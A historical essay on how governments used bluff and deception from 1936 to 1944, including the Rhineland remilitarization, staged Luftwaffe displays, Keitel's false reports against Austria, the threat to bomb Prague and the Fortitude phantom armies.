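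In *The British Perception of the Remilitarization of the Rhineland, 1936*, Huang (1973) argues that British policy rested on the belief that the Rhineland was undoubtedly German territory. When Flandin came to London, Lord Lothian, a prominent Liberal, told him that the Germans were "only going into their own back garden". Neville Chamberlain said that public opinion would not accept sanctions. By Flandin's account, the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, added that Britain was in no condition to risk war.

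This last point was largely true. In the staff talks that followed, Britain could promise only two divisions within fifteen days of the start of a war. Much of its fleet was in the Mediterranean because of Italy's war in Ethiopia, and the French navy's chief thought it would need two weeks to return once that crisis ended. Other governments were more encouraging. Poland assured France that it would honor its alliance, but Watt writes that the Polish foreign minister confidently expected France not to act when he said so.

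### Did the inflated estimate decide the matter?

The order of events suggests that the figure of 265,000 did not decide France's response. On 17 February, almost three weeks before the march, Maurin wrote to Flandin that France should act only in close agreement with Britain and the other Locarno powers. Two days later, Gamelin told the other service chiefs that France could not reoccupy the zone alone and could at best delay remilitarization. On 27 February, Flandin told the Belgian ambassador that France would not order general mobilization if Germany violated the zone, because that would be an aggressive step. On the evening of 7 March, he promised the British ambassador that France would not act alone.

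Three days later, Flandin met the British and hinted that France might intervene alone after all. He was bluffing an ally about French resolve, and the bluff was a poor one because he had already told London the truth.

*France and the Remilitarization of the Rhineland, 1936* (Schuker, 1986) is one of the main works against the idea that France missed a chance to stop Hitler. As Giro reports Schuker's case, France could hardly have acted differently, and the time to stop Hitler without risking a major war had already passed. Schuker particularly stresses that French public finances were so weak that a military operation would very probably have caused a financial crisis. The ministers do not seem to have discussed how to pay for an operation. Elections were also weeks away, and newspapers on both the left and the right opposed military action. The air minister, Marcel Déat, told the cabinet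 that if it ordered mobilization, parliament would throw it out the next day, unless a popular uprising did so first.

Sarraut also had a more accurate estimate, but it did not persuade the generals. He told them that France faced a symbolic force of at most 30 battalions, and they answered that they were not sure of this and that war was possible in any case. Fearon's model helps explain why a correct count might not have changed the outcome. It would have made France more confident of winning, but the expense, the lost election and the quarrel with Britain would have remained.

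The overestimates did have a gradual effect. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that years of inflated figures for German armaments had ruled out any limited response, because only a total national effort seemed large enough. On this view, the exaggeration helped to leave ministers with a choice between a total effort and no response, and they then found the total effort too expensive. This effect is difficult to separate from that of one-year service and the Maginot Line, which also pushed the army away from a limited response.

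Sarraut told the inquiry he suspected that the generals had proposed gigantic measures because they expected him to refuse. He was defending himself, as nearly all the witnesses were, but Dobler's accurate report had reached Paris, and the staff's own list counted the soldiers and police separately from the party men. Anyone who read the list could see that the extra 235,000 were party men.

### Flee or fight

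According to Giro, who sets out in detail a note Watt published in 1966 on the German orders for the Rhineland, the instructions of 2 and 3 March 1936 told the troops to hold the zone and stop an enemy advance. If a French offensive threatened to cross the Rhine, they were to fall back to a line along the Rur river, the Rhine and the Black Forest, and remove the bridges and anything else the French could use to cross. The three forward battalions were to occupy prepared positions and hold them as long as possible. Watt had written nearly the opposite in 1956, when he claimed that the troops were to withdraw if France acted, which would have made the operation a pure bluff.

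There was an order to withdraw, but it meant giving up ground under pressure, with most of the zone's eastern strip still in German hands. This was consistent with Blomberg's October 1933 order for local armed resistance to any invasion, whatever the resistance's chance of success. Lemay (2006), in *La remilitarisation de la Rhénanie en 1936*, goes further. He dismisses as legends the claims that the army had orders to evacuate the Rhineland if France reacted and that its leaders opposed the operation, which he finds they had wanted since the end of 1933.

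The written orders do not quite settle the question, because military countermeasures required Blomberg's approval and he was losing his nerve. Around 13 March, the German attachés in London cabled that the chances of peace and war were about even. Blomberg wanted to pull the three battalions out of Aachen, Trier and Saarbrücken, but Hitler ignored him. One of the attachés later wrote that Hitler himself had raged and wanted to withdraw until the foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, calmed him, but the attaché admitted he knew this only from hearsay.

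French intervention would therefore probably have met real resistance, and Germany would probably have lost. Jodl testified that the French covering army alone would have destroyed the German force. He was on trial for his life and had reason to make the operation look less like a step toward war, but France's advantage in trained men supports his claim. André François-Poncet, the French ambassador in Berlin, thought that Hitler would have responded with war, but that France would have fought it on far better terms than in 1939. Giro considers a fighting retreat to the Rhine the most likely result and leaves open what would have happened next.

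So the march was more a fait accompli than a bluff of either kind. Germany could not have won the war it was risking, but France would have had to start that war, so Germany needed only a small force and did not have to claim that it could win.

Evidence from those days shows that Germany's leaders were worried but soon relaxed. On 5 March Hitler asked Hossbach whether he could still stop the operation, and the next day he assured his cabinet that the other powers would only protest on paper. The propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, noted "disturbing news from London" in his diary, and soon afterward wrote that France was going to the League and so would not act, which was "the main thing". According to stories that Giro treats as unconfirmed, Berlin had learned of French reluctance in advance from a remark by Maurin, passed on by an admirer of Hitler, and from a hint by the Socialist leader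 Léon Blum.

Hitler's later accounts are more dramatic. His interpreter, Paul Schmidt, heard him say more than once that the 48 hours after the march were the most nerve-racking of his life, and that the Germans would have had to withdraw in disgrace if the French had moved. Max Domarus, who edited Hitler's speeches, warned that Hitler liked to call one decision after another the hardest or boldest of his life. Such stories made him look bolder by comparison with his generals.

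Hitler told another version on 12 February 1938 to Kurt von Schuschnigg, the Austrian chancellor, whom he had summoned to his house at Berchtesgaden. He said he had marched into the Rhineland two years earlier with a handful of battalions and would have had to retreat if France had marched. He wanted Schuschnigg to see that France, having let the chance to stop him go, would not fight for Austria.

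## Staged displays and sham preparations: the German air force, Austria and Prague

For more than a decade, Germany hid its military aviation, which the Treaty of Versailles banned. By the time Hitler met Schuschnigg at Berchtesgaden, the German government had spent three years exaggerating the strength of its air force, the Luftwaffe.

Allied inspectors made over 800 visits in six weeks of autumn 1924, but a liaison office in the German defense ministry obstructed them, and many sites had advance warning. Germany did its more important work beyond their reach, at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where it trained pilots and tested aircraft under a secret agreement of 1922. The officers sent there left the army only on paper, and their planes flew in disguised as mail carriers. The inspectors left Germany in January 1927, and other governments then relied mainly on military attachés, whose travels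 the German authorities watched and controlled.

In June 1933 the Nazi government announced that foreign aircraft had flown over Berlin and dropped leaflets. The historian Brett Holman, in Airminded's *The phantom phantom air raid — II*, finds that there were no such planes and that nobody had even seen any. The story made Germany look as if it needed fighters, because it could not chase off even a few planes dropping leaflets. English-language reports at the time strongly implied that the Germans had made up the raid to argue against the ban on their military aviation.

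In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force, and Hitler claimed that it already matched or surpassed Britain's. Wonders of World Aviation, a popular contemporary British publication, reported that Germany probably had fewer than 300 first-line aircraft, with 2,250 planned for the summer of 1937. Luftwaffe officials then had to make Hitler's claim look true.

### Repainted transports and invited guests

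The deception relied partly on mass flights over German cities. Crews repainted Junkers Ju 52 transports to look like new aircraft with bomb bays, and flew them alongside Heinkel and Arado fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. German squadrons did use Ju 52s as stopgap bombers, and sent some to bomb targets in Spain in 1936, but the planes performed badly in that role and soon went back to carrying cargo. The displays therefore misled foreigners more about what German planes could do in a war than about how many Germany had.

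The Dornier Do 17 bomber outran several foreign fighters at air shows and trials, but its builders had made the demonstration model by hand. According to Chris Intel Corner (2012), a blog on intelligence history, the one shown at Zurich had special engines. The Do 17s that reached the squadrons had smaller engines and were considerably slower. Germany instead hid the military purpose of the Heinkel He 111, which entered service as a ten-passenger airliner with a smoking lounge in the space meant for a bomb bay. The military version went into mass production soon after the 1935 announcement.

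Luftwaffe officials also relied partly on respected foreigners to convince others of German air strength. They gave Charles Lindbergh, the American who had flown the Atlantic alone in 1927, special permission to tour factories and fly German aircraft. He concluded that Germany had better planes and could mass-produce them, and told Allied officials that fighting would be foolhardy. In August 1938 General Joseph Vuillemin, chief of the French air force, attended the German army's summer maneuvers. The Spectator's *The German Transatlantic Flight* (1938) welcomed his friendly reception as a rare piece of good news from Germany. According to *Eighty years ago Berlin shares plummet* (Phillips, 2018), the Germans showed Vuillemin the Luftwaffe at full strength, and he reported to Paris that his own force would barely survive a week against it.

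A guest like Vuillemin was more convincing than a German press release because he knew aircraft and had no reason to flatter Germany. But his hosts chose what he saw, and the Luftwaffe's main weaknesses were shortages of supplies and spare parts, which were not visible on the airfields. In June 1938 Germany had only a quarter of the fuel and 6 percent of the aviation lubricants it would need on mobilization. After the crisis that autumn, the Luftwaffe's supply chief reported that the engines in its depots amounted to only 4 or 5 percent of those in service. Hermann Göring, who commanded the air force, had refused advice to put 20 to 30 percent of production into spare parts because he wanted aircraft totals that would impress Hitler and that Hitler could use to impress the world.

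The displays may have fooled Hitler too. Chris Intel Corner describes a July 1939 exhibition at the Rechlin test airfield, where Hitler saw aircraft well ahead of anything the Allies had. All were research models or had special equipment that factories could not mass-produce. According to the blog, the visit made Hitler more willing to risk war, but this is harder to establish because he had already been preparing to attack Poland for months.

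### What the inflated air force gained and cost

British estimates of German air strength stayed low for years, perhaps partly because higher ones would have obliged the government to act. Within months, they then rose above its actual level. Nobody outside Germany had a reliable figure. *The Production of Military Aeroplanes* (1939), an article in a British engineering journal, described estimates as ranging from the extremely cautious to the "fantastic and even ridiculous", depending on the forecaster's temperament.

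French opinion changed later. In September 1937 a French military leader was still telling the British that a "forest of guns" over the Maginot Line would keep German aircraft out of the land battle. Vuillemin's gloomy report followed within a year, just before the crisis over the Sudetenland, the German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia. At Munich on 30 September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany could have the territory.

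Fear of the Luftwaffe probably influenced that decision. *The German Air Force* (1939), in the same engineering journal, held that talk of German air superiority had helped shape opinion at the time of the agreement, and Neville Chamberlain, by then prime minister, reportedly took Lindbergh's assessment with him to Munich. The air threat also compensated for Germany's weakness on the ground in the west. General Jodl testified at Nuremberg, in Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT* (1946), that five fighting divisions and seven reserve divisions would have faced a hundred French divisions from fortifications that were still a building site. He was arguing that nobody in his position could have wanted a general war, so he had reason to make the defenses sound hopeless, but the French advantage was certainly large.

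Mihalka (1982), in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*, goes further and argues that deception deterred other powers from intervening in Hitler's coups of the mid- to late 1930s, something rearmament had not yet done. That claim is too strong for 1936, when France had several other reasons not to intervene. It fits 1938 better, though by then much of the air force was real. German factories delivered 3,350 combat aircraft in 1938, somewhat fewer than the 3,710 to 4,129 set out in successive plans for the year.

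By 1938 the larger error was about what the bombers could do to London. In the spring of 1939 General Hellmuth Felmy, who was in charge of planning an air war against Britain, told his subordinates that the Luftwaffe had none of the prerequisites for a successful bombing offensive. He still thought a massive attack on London might break British resistance, because Londoners had panicked during the Munich crisis. German displays had encouraged the fear that he was now taking into account in his planning.

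Exaggeration also gave Britain a reason to arm. In 1935, German claims and better-founded reports that Berlin had rehearsed a blackout considerably alarmed the cabinet, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The cabinet set up a committee under Sir Philip Cunliffe-Lister, which judged the position worse than ministers had supposed. The air minister, Lord Londonderry, was already pressing to reorganize the aircraft industry so that it could supply a much larger air force. Mihalka calls Winston Churchill, then a backbencher urging faster rearmament, an unwitting agent of exaggerated German claims.

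According to Mihalka, the Germans noticed in the late 1930s that inflated figures in the British press were pushing Britain to rearm. They then began a new deception, to suggest that German production would only keep pace with the current British program. Slantchev's model of feigned weakness includes the same incentive. But the two deceptions worked against each other, because Germany wanted to frighten its neighbors out of fighting that year without alarming them into building fighters for the next. It could not easily send one message to the diplomats and the other to the aircraft industry.

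Some of the fear of the Luftwaffe had gone by the outbreak of war. In a telegram published by the State Department, the French air minister still estimated that the Germans and Italians had 6,000 second-line planes against 2,700 for France, Britain and Poland, but he thought French fighters were now good and numerous enough to make daylight raids on Paris very risky. The Luftwaffe's reputation may have won Germany the Sudetenland without a war, but it also helped prompt the production of the aircraft that Germany faced in 1940.

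### Keitel's plan for false reports

Germany's pressure campaign against Austria in February 1938 lasted only days, and the written plan for it survives. In July 1936, Germany had recognized Austria's full sovereignty and promised not to interfere in its politics. The International Military Tribunal found that the German Nazi party nevertheless kept actively supporting the outlawed Austrian Nazi party, and that Germany then used the resulting incidents as an excuse to interfere. The Austrian party had attempted a coup in 1934, killing Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss.

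Hitler had three generals at hand when he received Schuschnigg on 12 February: Wilhelm Keitel, chief of the armed forces high command; Walther von Reichenau, who commanded the military district around Munich, next to the Austrian border; and Hugo Sperrle, an air force general who had served in Spain. Jodl noted in his diary that Schuschnigg came under the "heaviest political and military pressure" and signed at 11 p.m. Jodl had not been there, and later said that he had heard the story from Keitel and that it was "probably somewhat colorful". But Schuschnigg complained of the pressure to Franz von Papen, the German envoy in Vienna, who recorded the complaint at the time while publicly pretending there had been no pressure.

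The agreement would put Arthur Seyss-Inquart, a Nazi sympathizer and later a Nazi minister, in charge of the Austrian interior ministry, and so of the police. It needed the approval of President Wilhelm Miklas, who had not been at Berchtesgaden. The next afternoon, according to Jodl's diary in the trial transcript on PHDN, Keitel called Jodl and Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of military intelligence, to his apartment. Hitler wanted them to keep up the military pressure until the 15th "by shamming military action".

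Keitel's proposals, which became document 1775-PS at Nuremberg, start with an instruction to "take no real preparatory measures in the Army or Luftwaffe". No troops were to move or redeploy. Instead, as PHDN and a later day's transcript on PHDN show, he proposed the following:

- Agents in Austria, traveling agents and German customs staff at the border would spread "false but quite credible news".
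- They would report that the army corps in Munich had stopped all leave, that railway cars were gathering in Munich, Augsburg and Regensburg, and that police stations on the border had called up reinforcements.
- Customs officials would mention coming maneuvers by the mountain brigade around Freilassing, Reichenhall and Berchtesgaden.
- Radio operators would send a heavy traffic of make-believe messages within the Munich district and between Munich and Berlin.
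- Mountain troops would hold real winter maneuvers near the border, and there would be real training flights.

One of the planted stories was true, as Keitel noted on the list. General Wolfgang Muff, the German military attaché in Vienna, had been summoned to Berlin. An Austrian official who checked that item would have found it correct and might have trusted the others more. Mihalka quotes Ladislav Bittman, who once ran Czechoslovakia's disinformation section, as saying that a false story needs enough verifiable fact to win the victim's confidence.

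The plan also made one invention look like several independent reports. A traveling salesman's rumor is weak evidence, but it is more convincing if a customs officer has heard something similar and radio traffic from Munich has just jumped. Austrian intelligence could reasonably have treated that agreement as confirmation, unless it suspected that all three came from Canaris. Canaris went to Munich on 14 February, as soon as Hitler had approved the plan by telephone, with information from Jodl on where German garrisons were.

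### How much the sham added

Jodl wrote under the same date, "The effect is quick and strong." He added that Austrians had the impression that Germany was making serious military preparations. Miklas approved the agreement, and Seyss-Inquart joined the cabinet on 16 February. The American prosecutor argued from this sequence that the intimidation and rumors had worked.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The diary entry gives the deceivers' own opinion of their work, dated the day they started it. It describes an impression in Austria but does not mention Miklas, and the prosecutor produced no Austrian record of what the president had heard or believed. Miklas also had good reasons to give way without any rumors. His chancellor had come home frightened and had already signed, Germany was much stronger than Austria, and nobody was offering to help.

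Miklas had only Schuschnigg's account of what Hitler had threatened, and a threat made in a private house on a Saturday could seem less urgent by Tuesday. The false reports gave him signs of the threat that appeared to come from the border itself. They probably helped to sustain the existing threat and may have saved Germany a few days of argument, but they would probably not have achieved much without the meeting at Berchtesgaden.

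Germany had fabricated the evidence for a threat that it could have carried out. Jodl testified that Hitler had ordered the deception, that he himself had not suggested it, and that people had always played "false cards" in peace and war. He also insisted that Germany had no worked-out plan for invading Austria at the time. So German troops were not getting ready to invade, but they could have done so within days, as their invasion the next month showed.

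### The invasion that followed

The agreement lasted less than four weeks. On 9 March Schuschnigg announced a plebiscite on Austrian independence for the 13th, which he expected to win. The Waikato Times' *STATEMENT BY HERR HITLER* (1938) reported Hitler's later claim that he had proof of betrayal in a private letter, in which Schuschnigg told a provincial governor that he had yielded only to gain time until he had foreign opinion behind him. Hitler needed an excuse, so his account of the letter deserves some suspicion, but playing for time would have been reasonable for Schuschnigg. The sham preparations had ended on 15 February, so they could not stop him from calling a plebiscite in March.

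This time Germany used its army. Jodl testified, in the Harvard Law School Library transcript, that he first heard of the plan shortly before 11 a.m. on 10 March. Hitler had sent for Keitel, who learned of a staff study called "Otto" on a possible restoration of the Habsburg monarchy. The army had made no practical preparations for it. In his directive of 11 March, quoted in the transcript on PHDN, Hitler declared that he would invade Austria "if other measures prove unsuccessful" and ordered the forces to be ready by noon on 12 March.

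On the afternoon of 11 March, Jodl heard that only police would cross the border, but at 8:30 p.m. he heard that the army would go in after all. By then Schuschnigg had resigned under German ultimatums and told the country that its army would not resist. Miklas held out until about midnight before he made Seyss-Inquart chancellor. He had given way sooner in February, when the German preparations were mostly imaginary, but the demand then was much smaller, for a ministry rather than the whole government.

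According to Jodl, 70 percent of the armored vehicles and cars broke down on the roads to Vienna because their drivers had come straight from recruit training. The units that crossed were peacetime formations meant for a parade in Vienna, while those that might have fought Czechoslovakia or Italy stopped at the border. He said he had suggested the drivers wear goggles to protect their eyes from flowers. Jodl was on trial for planning aggressive war, so he had reason to describe an improvised parade, and his breakdown figure may be too high. If even half that many vehicles broke down, the army that took Austria without fighting was in poor condition to fight for it.

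Prosecutors at Nuremberg concluded, in the transcript on PHDN, that Germany had weakened Austria from within, cut it off from its friends, and then taken it by setting its military in motion and threatening force. This fairly describes how Schuschnigg fell. The occupation put an army behind the new rulers and made a plebiscite on Schuschnigg's terms irrelevant, which no rumor could have done.

While German troops prepared to cross into Austria, Göring tried to make Germany look less dangerous to Czechoslovakia. Vojtěch Mastný, the Czechoslovak envoy, came up to him at a ball in Berlin, trembling, and asked whether his country was next. Göring testified that he gave his word of honor that no German soldier would go near the Czechoslovak border, and asked that Czechoslovakia not mobilize (Nuremberg volume online at LSU, 1946). He maintained that the promise had covered only that occasion.

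In May Czechoslovakia mobilized against German troops that may not have been there. The chief of its general staff told the German military attaché, Rudolf Toussaint, that he had exact information about ten to twelve divisions near Dresden. Jodl testified that not one soldier had moved. Toussaint thought Prague wanted to force its allies to take a position. Germany got no concession from the reports, whoever started them. Hitler felt his silence had cost him prestige, and on 30 May he signed a new directive stating his unalterable decision to smash Czechoslovakia.

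### The threat to bomb Prague

The Munich Agreement left Czechoslovakia smaller and without its border defenses. On 14 March 1939 Slovakia declared independence under German pressure, and the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, an elderly former judge, traveled to Berlin to see Hitler. According to Peter Demetz's *Prague in Danger*, German troops already had secret marching orders when Hácha asked for the meeting.

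Hitler received Hácha at 1:15 a.m. on the 15th. Hewel (1939), *Record of a meeting between Hitler and Czech president Hacha*, contains the minutes taken by a German diplomat. In them, Hitler announces that the army will invade from all sides at 6 a.m. and that the air force will occupy the Czech airfields. He says that a German division will come for every Czech battalion, and that German troops have already crushed resistance at one barracks. He threatens to destroy the Czech army in two days if the Czechs fight, and promises them more autonomy than they ever had under Austria if they let the Germans in. Hácha answers that the situation is clear and resistance would be foolish, and asks how he is supposed to hold back a whole nation in four hours.

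The minutes do not mention any threat to bomb Prague. They stop, however, when Hácha and his foreign minister leave Hitler's study to talk to other Germans, and resume only after the two sides have settled the text of the agreement. The accounts of what Göring threatened that night differ:

| Account | What Göring or the Germans threatened |
|---|---|
| Report by the French ambassador, Robert Coulondre | 100 bombers would destroy Prague at 6 a.m. unless Hácha signed |
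| Göring to the British ambassador, May 1939 | He would bomb Prague if Germans were killed, a warning given after the Czechs had agreed |
| Göring at Nuremberg, 1946 | He would be sorry to have to bomb beautiful Prague, said to speed things up |
| Judgment at Nuremberg | He would destroy Prague completely from the air |

Coulondre's version comes from a newspaper text of his report, *How Czech Independence*, and the judgment is on PHDN. The British ambassador, Henderson (1939), recorded in *British Blue Book* that Göring "did not deny the fact" but said Hácha had been ready to sign from the start and only needed to consult Prague. According to Göring, the Czech government then agreed by telephone but could not promise that no battalion would open fire. In all four accounts, the Germans threatened to bomb the city, so there is little doubt that they did. The accounts differ on whether the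 threat secured Hácha's signature or only his help in preventing shooting afterwards. In Göring's self-serving 1939 version, the signature was voluntary.

Göring testified at Nuremberg that Germany had neither intended nor ordered the bombing of Prague, because the army could have broken any resistance without it. If that is true, the threat to bomb the city was a bluff about resolve. He had an obvious interest in denying that he meant to destroy a city, but his military argument is reasonable. German troops were due in Prague that morning, and bombing it at dawn would have exposed them to their own side's bombs.

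The weather also makes it doubtful that he could have raided Prague with 100 bombers at 6 a.m. Time reported a bitter wind and heavy snow over the Czech lands that week, and described Hitler driving to Prague that day through swirling snow and over icy roads. That same month General Albert Kesselring, one of the Luftwaffe's senior commanders, doubted that an average bomber crew could hit its target with any accuracy at night or in bad weather. A city is a large target, but crews would still have had to take off and find it. On a clear day soon afterwards, the Luftwaffe could certainly have bombed Prague, which was a short flight from German airfields.

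In the middle of the night in Berlin, Hácha had no time to find out whether German bombers were standing by or could fly. The threat was believable because German aircraft had wrecked the Spanish town of Guernica two years earlier. Coulondre reported that Hácha was close to collapse by the end. He signed before dawn and, according to German History in Documents and Images, ordered his army not to resist. The first German troops reached Prague at about 9 a.m.

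The bombing threat probably saved German lives and some hours, but the Germans would have taken Prague without it. The invasion was real, and according to the minutes, Hácha called resistance foolish before he left Hitler's study. The Germans disarmed what Time called one of the best-equipped armies in Europe, and Göring testified that the Skoda and Brünn arms works then took German orders. He also testified that he had warned Hitler, in a letter from the Riviera, that a move on Prague so soon after Munich would badly damage Chamberlain's prestige and might bring Churchill to power. On 31 March Chamberlain promised British support to Poland if Germany threatened its independence.

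## Phantom armies: Operation Fortitude, 1944

In the spring of 1944, as Britain and the United States prepared to invade German-occupied France, they used false radio traffic and planted reports to deceive the German high command, much as Germany had used them against Austria. Their plan to hide where the invasion would come was called Operation Fortitude. Fortitude North threatened Norway, and Fortitude South threatened the Pas de Calais, the part of the French coast closest to England. Fortitude South aimed to make the Germans expect the main attack near Calais and, after the real landing in Normandy on 6 June, to persuade them that Normandy was a diversion and the main attack was still to come.

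The second aim was more ambitious, because a deception about the place of an attack usually ends when the attack begins. Handel's *Strategic and Operational Deception in the Second World War* (1987) finds a model for it in Palestine in 1917, when General Edmund Allenby presented his real attack on Beersheba as a diversion from a main attack on Gaza. A defender who believes this keeps his reserves in the wrong place even after the fighting starts.

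### Starkey, the failed attempt of 1943

The Allies had tried sham invasions the year before. *Second World War Deception* (Bacon, 1998) describes Operation Cockade, a set of three feints planned for September 1943: Starkey against Boulogne, Wadham against Brest and Tindall against Norway. The planners wanted to relieve German pressure on Sicily and the Russian front, and to draw the German air force into a large battle over western Europe. They used double agents, decoy signals and fake troop concentrations, as they would again in 1944.

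But no invasion was coming, and Allied commanders did not want to commit many forces to a pretense. Starkey's planners asked for 2,300 sorties by American heavy bombers in 14 days, when the US Eighth Air Force had flown only 5,356 combat sorties in the previous eight months. Its commander, Ira Eaker, got this cut to 300, although his force eventually flew 1,841 bomber sorties. The planners also wanted two battleships as bait for German aircraft, but the Royal Navy refused to risk them. Starkey ended with a small fleet sailing toward Boulogne, and neither the German navy nor the air force responded. Wadham was even less believable, since Brest was out of range of the aircraft needed to support a landing.

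Germany moved ten divisions out of France to other fronts, which suggests that its high command was not very worried. Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the commander in the west, did expect an attack at Boulogne and was angry about losing the divisions. Handel blames Starkey's failure on a lack of preparation time and of real troops to make the invented ones convincing.

The German historian Klaus-Jürgen Müller, writing in the same collection, found a more mixed result in the German archives. In August 1943 Hitler sent most of the only armored division in Norway to the Calais area, partly because of reports that Allied forces were gathering in southern England. So the threat to France had some effect, but it drew away the troops that Tindall was supposed to hold in Norway.

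Cockade also left the Germans with a usefully inflated estimate of Allied strength. By Bacon's figures, they believed 51 Allied divisions were in Britain when there were only 17.

### Real divisions in false places

In 1944 the Allied invasion force in Britain was far too large to hide, so the deception planners gave part of it a false location and purpose under the name First United States Army Group, or FUSAG. The name belonged to a real American headquarters in London that was planning for the campaign in France. In the deception, FUSAG was an army group in southeastern England, opposite Calais, commanded by Lieutenant General George Patton. The Germans considered Patton the most capable Allied commander, and he was available because he was in disgrace for slapping two shell-shocked soldiers.

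MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes FUSAG as 11 non-existent divisions with 150,000 men. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Dummy landing craft*, however, FUSAG was supposed to consist of the First Canadian and Third US Armies, which were real and later fought in France. Much of the phantom army was therefore made up of real divisions in false places, and a German analyst who checked whether these divisions existed would have found that they did. Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*, gives an example from late April, when a double agent reported that the US 6th Armored and 28th Divisions had moved to the Dover area. One was still near Swansea, in Wales, and the other was in Wiltshire.

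The planners filled the gaps with notional units, which existed only in the deception. The notional British Fourth Army, headquartered in Edinburgh, was supposed to be preparing to invade Norway. It had notional corps at Stirling and Dundee, and also included the real 52nd Lowland Division. Agents said this division was training with mountaineering equipment, and they described the notional units' badges in detail. FUSAG's real divisions were needed in Normandy, so they had to be replaced. According to D-Day Overlord's *British phantom divisions (operation Fortitude)*, the Fourth Army then reappeared at Heathfield in Sussex as part of FUSAG. A notional Fourteenth US Army joined it.

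From 24 April a small team of radio operators sent the messages FUSAG would have sent as a working army group. When a real unit left for the embarkation ports, it stopped transmitting, and operators who stayed behind kept up its usual traffic. The British believed that German listeners could locate a headquarters to within five miles in a few hours, so the signals had to come from where the units were supposed to be.

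Dummy landing craft, lit at night, floated in the estuaries of southeastern England, and dummy radio masts stood around Dover. These probably mattered less, since few German aircraft got through to photograph them. Some of the radio work was also wasted, because the German units in Norway that should have been listening to radio traffic from Scotland had moved to Finland to listen to the Russians.

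### How the agents supplied the details

The Germans got most of the false picture from spies whom Britain controlled. MI5 had caught or recruited every German agent in the country, and the Twenty Committee, named for the double cross in the Roman numeral XX, decided what information the agents could send. Its chairman, John Masterman, believed that German staff officers wanted facts so they could draw their own conclusions. A report that a division had received arctic equipment was therefore more useful than a rumor that the Cabinet was discussing Norway.

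In the collection Handel edited, T. L. Cubbage describes how the agents' messages were prepared, drawing on the official history by Roger Hesketh, who was in charge of the agents' part in the deception at General Dwight Eisenhower's headquarters. Hesketh's staff decided what they wanted the Germans to believe. MI5's case officers then worked out how a particular agent could have learned it and wrote the message in that agent's style. General Bernard Montgomery's headquarters, which commanded the actual invasion, first had to approve every troop movement in a message, real or fictitious. A courier went back and forth almost daily.

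Hesketh traced 208 passages in German intelligence summaries to agents under MI5's control. Brutus supplied 91 of them and Garbo 86, while another agent, Tate, supplied only 11. Brutus was Roman Garby-Czerniawski, a Polish air force officer who claimed to be a liaison officer at FUSAG's headquarters.

Garbo was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who loathed Nazism. British officials turned him away three times in 1941, so he persuaded German intelligence in Madrid to send him to England as a spy. He went to Lisbon instead and made up his reports using a guidebook. In one he claimed that men in Glasgow would do anything for a liter of wine, and the Germans noticed nothing odd. MI5 brought him to London in April 1942. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented a network of 27 sub-agents, including a Venezuelan in Glasgow and a group of Welsh fascists in Swansea.

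Pujol and Harris built up Garbo's reputation partly with true reports that arrived too late to use. In November 1942 Garbo described a convoy leaving for North Africa. His letter was postmarked before the landings there but reached the Germans after them. They replied that his last reports had been magnificent.

Garbo did the same for the Normandy landing. On 5 June he told Madrid to listen at 3 a.m. for an urgent message, which would report that troops near Southampton had received embarkation kits, including vomit bags. According to MI5, the German operator missed the appointment, and Garbo complained that only his ideals kept him from quitting.

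### The message of 9 June

Three days after the landing, Garbo sent a much longer message. It listed the main formations, real and invented, in Sussex, Kent and East Anglia, and mentioned landing craft on two rivers in Suffolk. He said he had consulted three of his agents and concluded that Normandy was a trap. He reasoned that because the troops in the southeast had not moved, the Allies must be holding them for a second attack, probably in the Pas de Calais, once the German reserves had gone to Normandy. He put the Allied force in Britain before the landing at 75 divisions. The Allies would use at most 25 of them in Normandy, he said, leaving 50 for the second attack.

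German armor was just then starting to move. On 8 June the high command had released the rest of its armored reserve, and at 10:30 that evening Rundstedt's headquarters assigned the 1st SS Panzer Division and part of the 116th Panzer Division to the army group fighting in Normandy. The next day the 1st SS was leaving its area near Bruges, in Belgium. Meanwhile, Garbo's message was on its way to Hitler:

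1. Garbo's operator transmitted it to Madrid from 12:07 to 2:09 a.m. on 9 June.
2. Madrid sent a shortened version to Berlin later that morning.
3. Berlin's summary reached Hitler's headquarters in the Bavarian Alps at about 10:20 p.m., with a comment that nearly all of Garbo's reports in the past week had proved correct.
4. The intelligence liaison officer, Colonel Friedrich-Adolf Krummacher, underlined the words about a diversion. General Jodl initialed the message and passed it on to Hitler, who read it.
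5. At 7:30 a.m. on 10 June, Rundstedt's headquarters cited "certain information", put the Fifteenth Army, which guarded Calais and the Belgian coast, on alert, and halted the 1st SS.

Hesketh concluded that Garbo's message had decided the matter, though Cubbage overstates the case in thinking that Hesketh proved it beyond a reasonable doubt. The best witness, Field Marshal Keitel, said in his cell at Nuremberg that one could be 99 percent certain of it. But Keitel had not remembered the incident and had first suggested air reconnaissance as the cause. He changed his mind when he was shown the message by his interviewer, Hesketh's brother Cuthbert, who had worked on the deception himself.

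Jodl slightly preferred another report, which had arrived about three hours before Garbo's and also predicted a second attack at Calais. It came from Josephine, a supposed source of Karl-Heinz Krämer, a German in Stockholm whom Britain did not control. The two reports were probably not independent, although they seemed to confirm each other. Krämer had access to German intelligence files, and Hesketh believed he was copying Fortitude's story from them.

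A third candidate is Brutus. *Operation FORTITUDE (D-Day Deception)*, Tidewater's forum post summarizing an article by Craig Bickell, credits the halt to a message from Brutus on the night of 8 June that reported Patton as saying it was time to begin operations around Calais.

Krummacher wrote on Garbo's message that it confirmed "the view already held by us". So the message probably tipped a decision that other false reports had made likely. Hesketh admitted that no message would have swayed the Germans that morning if they had not already believed in FUSAG.

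### Reading the German replies

British codebreakers let the planners see how the Germans received the planners' false stories. German stations used the Enigma cipher machine, which they thought was secure, but Britain could often read the messages as quickly as the intended recipients. The planners learned from these messages that the Germans already believed a full British army was in Scotland, supported by an American corps, so Garbo's network reported that the Fourth Army's headquarters was in Edinburgh. If the Germans doubted a report, Garbo could blame a sub-agent and get rid of him.

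Before Britain employed Pujol, decrypts had shown how much the Germans trusted him. While he was still writing false reports in Lisbon, German submarines prepared to intercept a large convoy from Liverpool to Malta that he had invented.

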